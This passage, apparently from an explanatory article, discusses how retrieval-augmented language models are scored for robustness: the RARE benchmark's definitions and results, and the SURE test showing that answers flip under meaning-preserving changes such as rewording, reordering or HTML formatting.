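Overall robustness ranged from 0.42 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.57 for Qwen3-14B, far below the scores in the study by Cao and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how robustness is defined. The no-degradation rate counts a question as robust even if the model gets it wrong in every run, whereas RARE requires the right answer whenever the documents contain it.

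RARE also requires a model to answer from memory when the documents lack the answer, and to decline only if it can't. A system that must support every answer with its documents would therefore lose marks for correctly declining.

In the paper's results, altered documents were the weakest point for seven of the nine models, although the paper says this of all nine. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini did worse on real search results. The document score combines results on passages with the answer deleted, passages reworded by translating them into another language and back, and real search results. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model failed to abstain when the answer was missing or misread a passage that contained it.

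### Changes that leave the meaning alone

A model's answer can change when a document is presented differently, even if its meaning stays the same. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ACL conference in 2026) introduces a test for this called SURE. The test alters documents in 13 ways, which change their style, source (by having a model paraphrase them), sentence order, file format or metadata. An entailment check removes pairs of original and altered documents whose meanings differ, and a string match confirms that the answer is still there.

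The researchers count how many answers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These are results for Mistral-7B on questions it could also answer from memory, with a document that contains the answer:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 7.3% | 7.7% | 73.0 → 73.4 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 5.4% | 5.2% | 69.9 → 69.7 |
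| HTML format | 9.3% | 3.7% | 70.8 → 65.2 |
| Older timestamp added | 2.6% | 2.5% | 65.0 → 64.9 |

Simpler wording left average accuracy almost unchanged but altered the outcome for 15% of the cases. Some correct answers became wrong, which matters to anyone relying on them. Of the changes in the table, only HTML would be visible in a comparison of averages.

Larger models were more consistent, but GPT-4o's outcome still changed in 11% of a smaller set of especially difficult cases when the metadata included a Twitter link. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, was less consistent than V3. Depending on the type of change, R1 kept the same outcome in 83% to 88% of cases, compared with 94% to 97% for V3.

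Such changes happen whenever a builder replaces a document parser, converts web pages to plain text or adds dates to passages. The builder can measure the effect on the generator alone by doing the gold-only run before and after the change and counting how many answers switch from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.
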